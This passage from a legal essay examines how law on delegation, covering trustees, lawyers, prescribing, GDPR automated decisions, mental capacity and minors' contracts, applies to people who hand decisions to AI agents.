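Taken literally, the maxim would stop anyone responsible for others' money from getting help, so modern law has loosened it. In much of the United States, trustees can delegate whatever a prudent trustee would, including investment, if they choose the delegate carefully, set the terms and check on the work. English trustees can also hire someone to invest, but under the Trustee Act 2000 trustees of a private trust can't ordinarily let that person decide which beneficiary gets the money. Investing well is mostly a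 matter of skill, which an outsider may have more of, while choosing between a daughter who needs a house and a son who is in debt depends more on whom the family trusted to choose.

Delaware law similarly protects company directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. But directors still have to think for themselves. In 2011 an Australian judge found that directors of Centro, a shopping-center group, had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed more than A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on managers and auditors, but the judge held that they should have read the accounts closely enough to notice the error. A director who relies on an AI's summary of a 400-page board pack without opening the pack itself seems to run the same risk.

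Suppose a son manages his mother's money under a power of attorney with general authority. The Michigan statute lets him hire an accountant, or even an investment manager who picks the shares, but he can't pass on his own authority unless the document says so. If he chooses the manager carefully and keeps checking, he isn't liable for the manager's mistakes. This protection covers his use of another "person," so it probably doesn't apply if he connects an AI agent to his mother's account, unless the company behind the agent has taken on the job. Without the protection, a court would judge the agent's trades as his own.

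### Florida's lawyers and Utah's acne patients

The Florida Bar is considering how the same idea should apply to lawyers who use AI agents. Under its proposed advisory opinion, the agents should never take depositions (question witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims, or do anything else that requires a lawyer's own judgment, according to Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. A committee is due to vote on the opinion in the second week of December 2026. If it passes, a final vote will probably follow in the spring.

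Florida's 2024 opinion on generative AI already barred lawyers from delegating to it the negotiation of claims or any other function requiring "a lawyer's personal judgment and participation," according to JD Supra. The new proposal addresses software that acts with little supervision. An agent told to manage a lawyer's calendar might read her email and record her meetings, and either could breach a duty to a client. The proposal also recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program.

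Other bar groups are taking a similar approach. In August 2026, a New York City Bar committee concluded that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment," according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, include a guideline on AI systems authorized to act.

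Florida's ban concerns more than how well AI negotiates. The state's rules have long kept paralegals from negotiating on their own judgment too, even though a paralegal with 20 years' experience of injury claims may be better at it than a lawyer in her first week. A license is a rough sign of skill, but it also gives the client someone who owes her loyalty and whom the state can disbar. Software that negotiated better than every lawyer in Florida would still not give her either protection. The ban binds only lawyers, so a client who prefers an AI agent can generally represent herself and have it negotiate with the insurer for her.

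In Utah, by contrast, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in October 2026 in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions without an office visit. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. The AI treats only adults, can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and must choose from preapproved treatments.

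Utah's Office of AI Policy can relax a rule for one product for a limited, supervised time if the agency that regulates the field agrees, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla this relief for 12 months, without the state's endorsement. In return, Nolla's terms of service, unlike those of many shopping agents, may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes.

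Doctors had objected to an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it. The state refused. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and that each stage had to prove safe before the next could start. They added that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions, but less than six months later Nolla's AI was doing so.

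Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) criticizes pilots like these for moving from continuous to occasional human review. Utah's officials want that change, provided the results are good enough. They treat the limit on who may prescribe as a question of safety, which they can test. The Nolla system has done well so far, with clinicians agreeing with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. That figure doesn't show who was right in the remaining cases, and the wrong acne cream does much less harm than the wrong heart drug. Success here would therefore be a reason to try a slightly riskier treatment next, but not to go straight to a much riskier one.

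Utah can't decide alone whether AI may prescribe. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She also asked whether federal law limits such prescribing to licensed human physicians.

The two states differ partly because the work differs. Doctors can largely agree on whether a patient's acne has cleared, while a good settlement depends on what the client wants and how much risk she can stand. The rule-makers also differ. In Florida, lawyers are deciding what only lawyers may do, and they have an obvious interest in the answer. Utah's rule-makers have an interest too, because the legislature created the state's AI office partly to foster innovation.

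### Public power

An official who grants permits or assesses taxes uses power that belongs to the public, so she can't delegate it just because she wants to. Legislatures can let officials delegate, and often do, but courts may still ask whether a human decided anything.

The Australian tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter saying that a lump sum would clear his debt, including interest. He paid, and the office later asked for more interest. In 2018, two of three federal judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had made up their mind to waive the interest. The tax office was therefore not bound by its letter, although Air Canada had to stand by what its chatbot told a customer. Requiring a human decision can thus hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision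 as the official's own.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule covers companies as well as public bodies, and a standard example is automatically refusing someone's online loan application. Adding a token human reviewer doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

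The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make the contract exception easier to use.

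Article 22's consent exception allows machines to make these decisions if the person affected agrees. A woman who expects a human to be prejudiced, for example, can agree to have software assess her loan application. The exception is less useful for decisions made by the state. According to the regulation's preamble, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially with a public authority, and someone who needs a housing benefit can hardly apply elsewhere. A government that wants to automate such decisions will usually need a law authorizing them.

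Article 22 of the GDPR would still serve a purpose even if the software were perfect. There would be fewer mistakes to contest, but someone refused a benefit may also want to argue that the rule is unfair, or that it was written without a case like hers in mind. She needs to reach someone with the power to act on that argument.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister that would oversee public contracts and keep corruption out of them. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the presidential decrees behind the appointment. They argued that the government had created a ministry and assigned powers with no basis in law.

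The court rejected the request by a majority on October 8, 2026, so the decrees remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). It did so partly because the lawmakers lacked standing and partly because the decrees had no independent legal effect to review. But it also held that AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. When the full decision came out on November 9, Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported the court's reasoning that no new ministry existed. 24 Orë's headline that day, *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), called Diella an AI platform and not an official.

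Rama's case for Diella rests on the quality of its decisions, since software has no relatives who bid for contracts. The people who configure it may have such relatives, but the court's answer would be the same even if they didn't. Diella can keep its title and rank bids, but a company that loses a contract is still entitled to an answer from a human official, who can hardly give Diella's decision as the whole explanation.

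## What must an adult be able to understand in order to delegate?

Even when the law lets people delegate a decision, a particular adult may lack the capacity to do so. A 72-year-old woman with early dementia may be unable to manage her savings but still able to choose someone to manage them, because under a leading English case she only has to understand the power she is giving. American law is stricter, and neither country has a settled test for what she must understand about an AI agent.

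### How courts and clinicians judge capacity

Under section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an adult is presumed to have capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help her have failed. A woman with dementia who understands what she is doing may, like any other adult, spend a month's wages on a parrot. *Presumption of capacity*, Karim and Hurst's note on a 2025 ruling, explains that the presumption holds even for someone who refuses an assessment. The court in that case gave little weight to expert opinions based only on paperwork.

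Under section 2 of the Act, a person lacks capacity for a particular matter if she can't make a decision about it at the time because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary. Her age or appearance isn't enough to establish this, and neither is a condition that might lead people to assume she lacks capacity.

Under section 3, she must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate her decision by any means. The information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice and of not choosing. It can be explained in simple words or pictures, and she may still have capacity if she forgets the conversation later that day. Buying the same coat twice is some evidence about her memory, but it doesn't show whether she can decide who should pay her electricity bill when the decision has to be made.

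American courts also assess capacity for the particular act. The Texas court in *Jensen v. Kisro* (1977) observed that someone may be able to make a will but not to carry out a complex business deal.

Clinicians often judge capacity by four abilities that the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum set out: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Appreciation means seeing that the facts apply to oneself. A man has understanding but lacks appreciation if he can explain that people with dementia miss bills, yet insists that he never has, despite the pile of final notices on his table. In Grisso and Appelbaum's 1995 study, about half of the patients in hospital with schizophrenia did adequately on all the measures of the first three abilities, so a diagnosis alone is a poor guide to capacity.

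The English Act doesn't list appreciation separately, but Northern Ireland's does, as *In the Matter of JG* (Humphreys, 2026) notes. The word carries some risk, because an assessor may mistake a patient's disagreement about her situation for a failure to appreciate it.

Under section 15 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the usual American starting point, a contract is voidable if mental illness or defect leaves a person unable to understand its nature and consequences in a reasonable manner. It is also voidable if she understands it but can't act reasonably, and the other side has reason to know of her condition. If the terms were fair and the other side didn't know, she may lose the right to cancel once canceling would be unjust.

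Grace Ortelere, a New York teacher on leave after a breakdown, understood her pension options well. She chose the one that paid most while she lived and left her husband nothing, and she died two months later. In 1969 New York's highest court let her husband challenge the choice because her illness might have kept her from acting reasonably and her employer's retirement board had reason to know of it. A shop that sees only an order from a customer's account is much less likely to notice signs of illness, so this part of the rule will rarely help someone who buys through an AI agent.

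### Choosing someone else to decide

Macfarlane (1988), in *Patients and Powers of Attorney*, explained to psychiatrists that an ordinary power of attorney failed just when most people expected to need it. From March 1986, people in England and Wales could make an enduring power, which survived the maker's loss of capacity. But many families think of this only after someone's mind has begun to fail, so courts soon had to decide whether a person in that condition could still make one.

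Macfarlane was Master of the Court of Protection, which oversees the affairs of people who lack capacity. In *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F* (1988), the Master had refused to register an enduring power of attorney. The woman who made it understood it when she signed it, but mental disorder had already left her unable to manage her property. The refusal has some logic, since it seems odd that someone could give another person a power she couldn't use herself.

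Hoffmann, the High Court judge who heard the appeal, saw nothing illogical in letting someone delegate what she could not do herself. A person may understand that something needs doing without understanding how to do it. The test was whether she understood the nature and effect of the document, even if she could not have carried out every act it authorized.

She still had to know more than that "Cousin William" would look after her property. Hoffmann accepted that she should understand four things. The first two, which applied only if the document gave such wide powers, were that her attorney could take complete authority over her affairs and that he could generally do anything with her property that she could have done. The other two were that his authority would continue if she became mentally incapable, and that she couldn't then revoke the power without a court's confirmation.

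Hoffmann also thought the standard needn't be too high, because the statute protected the maker in other ways. An attorney who believed she was losing capacity had to apply to register the power and notify her and her relatives. The relatives could object that he was unsuitable or had put pressure on her, and the court could demand his accounts.

Macfarlane doubted that the ruling would help someone whose money was already in the hands of a court-appointed receiver. In April 2026, a court in Northern Ireland, which still uses enduring powers of attorney, let a man in a similar position make one. The man, known as JG, is 30, makes garden furniture, and has cerebral palsy and a learning disability because of medical negligence. A court held his compensation, originally about £3.2 million, and controllers managed his affairs. He was frustrated by how hard it was to get his own money, and his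 swimming pool was out of use for two years partly because of the delays.

JG signed a power of attorney naming his mother and a law firm's trust company. A judicial officer refused to register it, partly because the money would leave the court's close supervision. Humphreys overturned the refusal. The finding that JG couldn't manage his affairs didn't settle whether he was able to choose someone to manage them. Two psychiatrists had found that he understood all four points, although one of them had concluded six months earlier that he didn't yet understand them. Humphreys also rejected a late argument that the court should first decide whether the power was in JG's best interests.

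England and Wales replaced enduring powers with lasting powers in 2007, and the position there is slightly less certain. In a 2022 case, Mr Justice Poole listed seven things a person must understand to make a lasting power, including who the attorneys are, when they can act, and the pros and cons of signing. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2022) comments that he did not decide whether someone can make a lasting power without being able to make every decision it covers, though his approach is consistent with that being possible.

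Singapore's Family Justice Courts considered the capacity to delegate in *XKG v XKF* (2025), under a statute that closely follows the English one. An 87-year-old woman with moderate dementia had signed a document appointing her brother to make decisions for her. He was 91, lived in the United States and hadn't visited Singapore since 2010. She told the psychiatrist who certified the document that she trusted her brother most and that her son didn't care about her. On the same day, she signed a statement that her brother was the true owner of two properties. The properties belonged to a company in her name that she didn't know existed.

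The judge, Teh, held that the woman lacked capacity to make the power of attorney because she couldn't understand what the document was or what it would let her brother do. She had to do more than pick someone she trusted, since the form also required her to decide matters such as whether he could sell her home without asking a court. She didn't need perfect recall of her circumstances or detailed knowledge of the law, and Teh warned that too high a bar would take away the freedom the statute protects.

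### The American rule on principals

Under section 3.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an individual can act as a principal if, when the agent acts, she "would have capacity if acting in person" (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). A woman who couldn't understand the sale of her house therefore couldn't sell it through her nephew, even if she perfectly understood what she had asked him to do.

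Section 3.08 softens this by allowing durable powers of attorney, but the principal must have capacity when she signs one, and states differ on how much she needs. The Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Determining Competency to Sign a Durable Power of Attorney* lists abilities that a California judge would probably consider, including reasoning logically, using abstract concepts, and planning in one's own rational self-interest. JG might have found that standard harder to meet than Hoffmann's four points. The last ability is also in tension with the freedom to make unwise decisions.

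The rules rest on different assumptions about who supervises the agent. Ordinary agency relies on the principal. Hoffmann could require less of the principal because relatives and a court were also supervising the agent. When a woman with dementia delegates her shopping to an AI agent, there may be nobody supervising it.

### The four points applied to an AI agent

The following applies Hoffmann's reasoning to a new case and is not the law anywhere. Software can't hold a power of attorney, and *Re K* was about a formal document. But his four points translate fairly well into things the 72-year-old woman should understand before she lets an AI agent shop for her.

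1. What it can do. The agent will buy things and pay for them without asking her. If she thinks it will only suggest things, she hasn't understood the most important fact about it. If it can also cancel her subscriptions or write to people in her name, she needs to know that too.
2. What it can do it with. A prepaid card with $200 on it is very different from a link to her savings. She needn't know her balance to the dollar, but she should know which accounts the agent can reach and roughly how much it could spend.
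3. How long it goes on. The agent will keep ordering until someone stops it or its permission runs out, even if she has lost capacity in the meantime. Whether the law would still treat her permission as good by then is a separate question.
4. How to stop it. The maker of an enduring power can't freely cancel it after losing capacity. She could switch off an AI agent at any time, if she remembers that it exists and how to do it. Martin (2023), in *Lambourne v Marrable*, sets out Queensland's statutory list for enduring powers, which includes understanding that a maker who can no longer revoke the power can't effectively oversee its use either. She should understand the same about the agent, and be able to show how she would turn it off.

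She could show all this in an ordinary conversation, in her own words. Tapping "agree" four times would show very little.

Hoffmann's argument for a fairly low standard doesn't apply to AI agents, however, because it relied on protections they usually lack. Nobody has to notify her children when she installs one, and no court can call for its accounts. It seems better to replace these protections with a low spending limit, a permission that expires every few months, and copies of the receipts for her daughter. Requiring her to understand more, including how often such agents buy the wrong thing, would mean giving her long explanations, which are what she is least able to use.

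Limiting the agent to groceries and household bills would also help. Under section 7 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person who lacks capacity to contract must still pay a reasonable price for necessary goods and services. So in England she would have to pay for most of what the agent bought, even if her permission turned out to be invalid.

### Do riskier choices need more capacity?

If a small spending limit makes the delegation safer, perhaps she also needs less capacity to agree to it. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that a test of capacity has to balance respect for people's choices against protection from harm, so it should demand more as the expected harm grows. On their view, a patient might be competent to accept a safe, life-saving operation but not to refuse it.

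Mark Wicclair objected that this makes little sense if capacity is an ability, because the patient has the same facts to understand whether she says yes or no. He also worried that doctors could raise the standard whenever they disliked an answer. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert thought that a competent patient could make a seriously irrational choice, and that a doctor who wants to override it should have to justify doing so openly, without calling the patient incompetent.

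Defenders of the sliding scale can reply that risky choices tend to require a person to understand more. This is often true, but then complexity, rather than risk, raises the standard. A transfer of $100,000 is about as easy to understand as one of $10. Critics can also accept that high stakes call for better evidence that the person understands. A bank might take a customer's word that she understands a $10 payment and have someone talk to her about a $100,000 one, while requiring the same ability to understand in both cases.

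Some judges' statements fit the sliding scale. In *Re Beaney* (1978), an English judge held that a small gift requires little understanding, while giving away one's only valuable asset requires as much as making a will. In a 1992 case about refusing a blood transfusion, Lord Donaldson said that a more serious decision requires greater capacity. Both statements could also mean that a more serious decision has weightier consequences to understand, which is closer to the wording of the 2005 Act.

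Martin rejected a related argument in Queensland. Harvey Marrable, the founder of a large bakery business, had canceled the powers of attorney he had given members of his family, and they claimed that he had lacked capacity when he did so. They argued that the more complicated a person's assets and circumstances are, the more he has to understand to make or cancel a power. Martin said that "this is a case about capacity, not wisdom." The family's view would make it harder for rich people than for poor people to choose their own attorneys.

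For AI agents, the critics seem to have the better argument. Suppose the 72-year-old's agent pays her heating bill on time, which she often forgets to do. Switching it off could then be riskier than leaving it on, so on a sliding scale she might be competent to start the agent but not to stop it. Someone who strongly favors protecting her might accept that, but it would be a strange rule when she agreed to use the agent on the understanding that she could turn it off. Checking her understanding more carefully before the agent gets access to her savings would guard against much of the same harm.

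### The UN committee's objection

Some people think a test of mental capacity should never decide whose choices count in law. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognizes that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the ability to hold and exercise rights, for example by signing a contract or a power of attorney. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention concluded that a lack of mental capacity, real or perceived, can't justify denying someone legal capacity.

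The committee rejected functional tests like the one in section 3 of the English Act for two reasons. First, assessors in practice apply them only to people with disabilities. A man with no diagnosis can put his pension into a friend's restaurant without anyone testing whether he weighed the risks. Second, the committee doubted that anyone can accurately assess how another person's mind works. It wants states to help people decide instead of deciding for them. If nobody can find out what someone wants even after real effort, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on what they think is good for her.

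Melvyn Freeman and colleagues replied in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015) that this could harm the people it is meant to help, for example by leaving some without treatment they need. If capacity never matters, a woman with advanced dementia who signs away her house would also have to show that someone pressured or deceived her to get it back. The 87-year-old in Singapore is a difficult case for the committee because her wish to appoint her brother may well have been sincere.

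Others want to keep the test and change whom it covers. In 2014, the Essex Autonomy Project, a research group at the University of Essex, criticized the English Act for applying only to people with an impairment of the mind or brain. Removing that condition would answer the charge of discrimination, but not the doubt about whether anyone can reliably assess how another person's mind works. It would also mean that many more people could have their choices questioned.

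The committee's comments are influential but don't bind states. Britain has ratified the convention and kept its own capacity test, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. But in 2018 Peru largely replaced guardianship for disabled adults with support, keeping an exception for people in a coma.

According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held in 2026 that someone who lacks capacity to decide about her care and where she lives can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive her of liberty. If she consents, she loses the protection of Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, including its guarantee that a court can review her detention.

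Suppose the woman of 72 couldn't explain what her shopping agent does. Under both the English Act and the committee's approach, someone should first help her understand it, perhaps by explaining it more simply or by having her daughter beside her. If she still couldn't understand, the Act would have others decide whether the agent was in her best interests, taking her wishes into account. Under the committee's approach, they would instead try to work out what she wants, and if she wants the agent, she should have it.

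## Can children and teenagers delegate to AI?

In most of the United States, teenagers can let an AI agent shop for them and can usually cancel what it buys. In California, however, a minor cannot "give a delegation of power." If asking an AI agent to buy things counts as such a delegation, a 15-year-old who does so has not authorized any of the purchases. If the agent is only a tool, he has made the purchases himself and has to cancel any he doesn't want.

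### How a minor cancels a contract

The infancy doctrine lets minors back out of most of their contracts. *CyberInfants* (Preston, 2012) dates it to the fifteenth century or earlier. In almost every state, the doctrine covers anyone under 18.

Suppose the boy buys a $400 scooter. He can disaffirm the sale until he turns 18 and for a reasonable time afterward, unless he has confirmed the contract as an adult. In California, any clear sign that he rejects the contract is enough. He must reject all of it. Most states also make him return the scooter if he still has it, though California no longer does. In most states the shop then owes him the full $400, even if he has bent the front wheel. About a dozen states let the shop deduct something for wear.

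A parent can cancel a child's purchase only on the child's behalf, and a parent who signs a contract herself may still owe money under it after the child cancels. Proskauer's *Berg v. Traylor* (2007) summarizes the case of Craig Traylor, a 10-year-old actor whose mother had signed a contract giving his manager 15% of his earnings. A California court let Craig cancel the contract but held his mother to it.

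The main exception is for necessaries, such as food, clothing and medical care that a parent can't or won't provide. A minor has to pay a reasonable price for these, which may be less than the agreed price. Preston and Crowther (2012), in *Minor Restrictions*, explain the exception as mercy toward minors who must fend for themselves, since few people would sell to them otherwise. The exception rarely covers a minor who lives at home. In a 1908 English case, a tailor couldn't make a Cambridge student pay for 11 fancy waistcoats, because the student already had enough clothes.

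The boy could also lose his protection by lying about his age. In some states a minor who lies this way loses the right to cancel, and in others the seller can sue him for fraud. Preston doubts that a website can rely on a line in its terms stating that the user is an adult. Entering a false birth date to get an adults-only shopping agent is a more deliberate lie than accepting such terms, so it would put him at greater risk.

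### Paying for benefits already enjoyed

Sellers complain that a teenager can use something up and then get the money back. The Restatement (Third) of Restitution, a 2011 summary of American law on returning unfair gains, supports their position. Under section 33, a minor who cancels must pay for benefits received if keeping them for nothing would be unjust, provided the seller acted in good faith and on reasonable terms.

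Preston and Crowther object that this rule had little support outside New Hampshire. They also think it would replace a clear right with a lawsuit about the seller's motives, and that most teenagers would give up on the lawsuit. The section does let judges excuse a minor from paying where payment would defeat the purpose of the protection, but in their view this restores the old rule only after expensive litigation.

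They seem right about small online purchases, where a lawyer would cost far more than the refund. The sellers' case is stronger when a minor pays the standard price in a competitive market, and Preston accepts that the doctrine may be unwarranted there. Game currency usually isn't sold in such a market, because the company that runs the game sets the price.

English law is less generous to a minor who has already paid. Under the common-law rules O'Hare sets out in *Agency, Infancy and Incapacity*, minors must pay a reasonable price for necessaries and honor contracts of work or training that benefit them. They can back out of lasting commitments such as a lease, and most other contracts bind them only if they confirm them as adults. But a minor who has paid for something and used it generally can't recover the money. In an 1889 case, a minor who had used some furniture for several months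 could not recover what he had paid. Since 1987, English courts have also been able to make a minor return goods where that is fair.

### When a minor appoints an agent

Older common law treated a minor's appointment of an agent much more strictly than a minor's purchase. In 1765 Lord Mansfield held that a deed a minor delivers in person is voidable, but a power of attorney from a minor is void. The US Supreme Court repeated his rule in *Dexter v. Hall* (1872). The rule makes some sense, because a boy who sells his horse through an agent may learn of a bad bargain only after the horse has gone, whereas if he sells it himself he at least meets the buyer and hears the price.

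Most American courts have since moved away from this rule. Clark, in *Appointment Of Agent*, noticed that nearly all the old cases involved powers to sign deeds or to concede a lawsuit, and that later courts tended to limit the rule to those powers. Another treatise, *Contracts Of An Infant Which Have Been Held Void*, finds no reason for a broader rule except "the antiquity of the rulings." In England, Lord Denning declared in 1953 that a minor could not appoint an agent by any means. O'Hare reports that in 1970 Denning admitted this had been "too wide." Denning then held that minors can appoint an agent to do anything they could lawfully bind themselves to do in person.

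California deliberately chose the opposite rule. In 1864 its highest court let a minor sign a promissory note through an agent, but the state's 1872 code reversed that. The provision survives as section 6701(a) of the Family Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*. Section 6701 also bars minors from making contracts about land, or about personal property not in their "immediate possession or control."

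The California Supreme Court's *Hakes Investment Co. v. Lyons* (1913) shows how strong these bans are. In 1875 a 14-year-old boy named Lyons signed away a half share in 160 acres of San Diego for a stated price of one dollar. He did nothing about it until 1910. The court held that the deed had never had any effect, so Lyons hadn't needed to cancel it and could not have ratified it. Under the court's reasoning, a minor's delegation would also have no effect from the start.

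In *Morgan v. Morgan* (1963), the California Court of Appeal applied that ban to a former child actor's paychecks. Wesley Morgan couldn't undo the endorsements he had signed himself, because a court had approved the contract under which he was paid. But he had also let his talent agency endorse 30 checks in his name, and the Court of Appeal held that this permission was void. The agency, which had already passed most of the money on to him, had to hand over the $763.44 it had kept as commission.

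### The Facebook cases

In 2011 a boy known as I.B. gave his mother $20 in cash so he could spend that amount on her card in a Facebook game called *Ninja Saga*. Facebook stored the card number. I.B. kept buying things, thinking he was using play money, and charged several hundred dollars to the card. Another boy, J.W., took his parents' debit card and spent more than $1,000.

In the Northern District of California's *I.B. ex rel. Fife v. Facebook, Inc.* (2012), the boys argued that they had delegated to Facebook the power to charge their parents' cards. Judge Claudia Wilken held that the purchases were not delegations because Facebook was selling to the boys, not acting as their agent. She let two other claims go ahead without deciding whether they would succeed. The boys could argue that the contracts were void because the parents' money was not in the boys' possession or control, and that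 they could disaffirm the contracts even though I.B. had already spent his credits. Fortune (2015) reported that a later judge let the claims proceed as a nationwide class action but without group refunds. The case settled in 2016.

Another group of minors objected to Facebook's use of their names and pictures in advertisements. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook, Inc.* (2015), the Ninth Circuit rejected their claim and explained that a minor delegates power by appointing an agent to act on the minor's behalf and for the minor's benefit. Facebook had used the pictures for its own benefit. The minors hadn't disaffirmed their contracts either, because they had kept using Facebook after suing it. The ruling offers the clearest modern definition of "delegation of power", though it is not binding precedent.

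The judges also read the ban on property contracts more narrowly than Wilken had, saying it exists to stop minors from signing away future rights. That makes it less certain that a purchase is void merely because a child paid with a parent's card. In *T.T. v. Supercell, Inc.*, in the Northern District of California, a boy who had bought game currency with his own money argued instead that the items were never in his control, because the company's terms let it change or delete them at any time. The judge let the claim proceed without deciding whether it was right.

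### Who pays for the gems?

Suppose the 15-year-old lives in California and tells an AI agent to keep his game stocked with gems, the game's currency. Over a month, the agent charges $240 to his own bank card.

If the AI is his agent, it fits the Ninth Circuit's definition better than Facebook did, because it buys for him and for his benefit. His delegation would then be void and the purchases unauthorized. He wouldn't have to cancel them, and the game company couldn't make him pay any unpaid balance. But if the agent had found gems at 70% off and the company refused to deliver them, he would have no contract to enforce. A refund wouldn't be certain either. In *Morgan*, the court refused to make some banks pay for checks that the minor's mother had endorsed without authority, because the banks had acted in good faith and she had received the money with the minor's consent.

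This reading would be riskiest for the AI company. Software can't be sued, so the boy would have to argue that the company was his agent. If he succeeded, the company might have to give up any commission it had earned, as the talent agency did. The game company could also sue the AI company for claiming authority it didn't have.

If the AI is a tool, the boy bought the gems himself. The purchases stand until he disaffirms them, so he can keep the discounted gems. Under the Northern District of California's reading of state law in I.B.'s case, if he wants his $240 back, he doesn't have to return unused gems or pay for the ones he has used. The game company will probably argue, as Supercell did, that refunding used gems is unfair. It may also argue that he affirms the contract if he keeps playing. The AI company has largely no part in the dispute, though he can also disaffirm his own contract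 with it if he stops using the agent.

Courts are much more likely to treat the software as a tool than as an agent. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool in 2026, and the agents in the California cases were people or companies. Treating it as a tool would leave the boy with less protection against software that shops out of his sight than Morgan had against an agency that cashed his checks. Most teenagers would lose little, since they could still cancel bad purchases and keep good ones. But a boy has to notice a purchase before he can cancel it, which is harder when he has told the software not to ask him.

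His mother can't disaffirm in her own right on either reading. Her position is worse if the agent runs on her account, which is likely because the best-known agents are for adults only. The game company then sees an adult customer, and she has agreed to the AI company's terms. She could say he used her card without permission, as the parents in the Facebook case did, but that is difficult to argue if she set up the agent and gave him the password.

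In *Minors’ Suit Over Facebook Credits Survives in Part*, Balasubramani (2012) suggested that merchants ask for a password at every purchase. A face scan before each payment would make it even harder for a parent to deny having approved it, unless the device also recognizes the child's face.

A minor with a good claim may still be unable to bring it before a judge. *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025) describes a December 2025 ruling in a suit against the game company Moon Active. A minor had rejected "all contracts" with the company, but the judge held that an arbitrator had to decide whether the contract was valid, because the minor hadn't specifically challenged the clause that assigned that question to arbitrators.

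### Age checks and parental consent

The infancy doctrine applies after a purchase, but Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have passed app store laws meant to involve a parent beforehand. The model for such laws requires the store to sort users by age, link each minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent to every download and in-app purchase. A federal judge blocked the Texas law, but an appeals court let it take effect. On July 6, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to block it while the appeal continues, according to Inside Privacy (2026). Alabama's law takes effect in January 2027.

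California, Colorado and Illinois instead make operating system companies ask for a user's age and pass it on to apps. These laws don't require parental consent for downloads or purchases.

The app-store model doesn't suit AI agents well. A mother might approve the download of a shopping agent once, and the agent might then buy from a hundred websites. If those orders don't count as in-app purchases, she has in effect consented to all of them without seeing any.

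A US Senate bill, the *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, would require children under 13 to use a family account and those aged 13 to 17 to get a parent's consent before opening any account. Parents with a family account could turn off financial transactions and read every conversation. The most protective settings would apply by default, and would stay fixed for a teenager whose parent consented but didn't open a family account. A 15-year-old could therefore buy things through a chatbot only if a parent had opened a family account and allowed purchases.

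Senator Ted Cruz and three colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on April 28, 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. That summer, Inside Privacy called it unclear whether any of the federal bills on children's online safety would advance. The bill has gaps. It wouldn't require companies to check ages, although they would have to act on what they know or should know about a user's age, perhaps including what they can infer from the user's behavior. It also exempts chatbots with a narrow purpose, which might include some that only shop.

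In *Age-Gating for Contract, not Content*, Littlejohn (2026) argues for requiring age checks and parental consent for online contracts in general. He argues that apps treat children as customers and bypass their parents. In his view, even a free app makes a contract with its users, because they give it their data in exchange. He also thinks a law about contracts should survive free-speech challenges better than one about content, though the judge who first blocked the Texas law treated it as a restriction on speech.

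Littlejohn's argument is strongest for data, since a child can return unused gems but can't easily take back a year of private conversations. It is weaker where he treats minors as unable to consent to these contracts, because minors can make most contracts and keep the ones they like. *Court Rules That Kids Can Be Bound By Facebook’s Member Agreement*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog about an earlier ruling in the *C.M.D.* case, explains that online terms bind minors until they cancel them. Checking everyone's age would also burden adults, although Littlejohn answers that some methods can confirm a person's age without revealing who they are.

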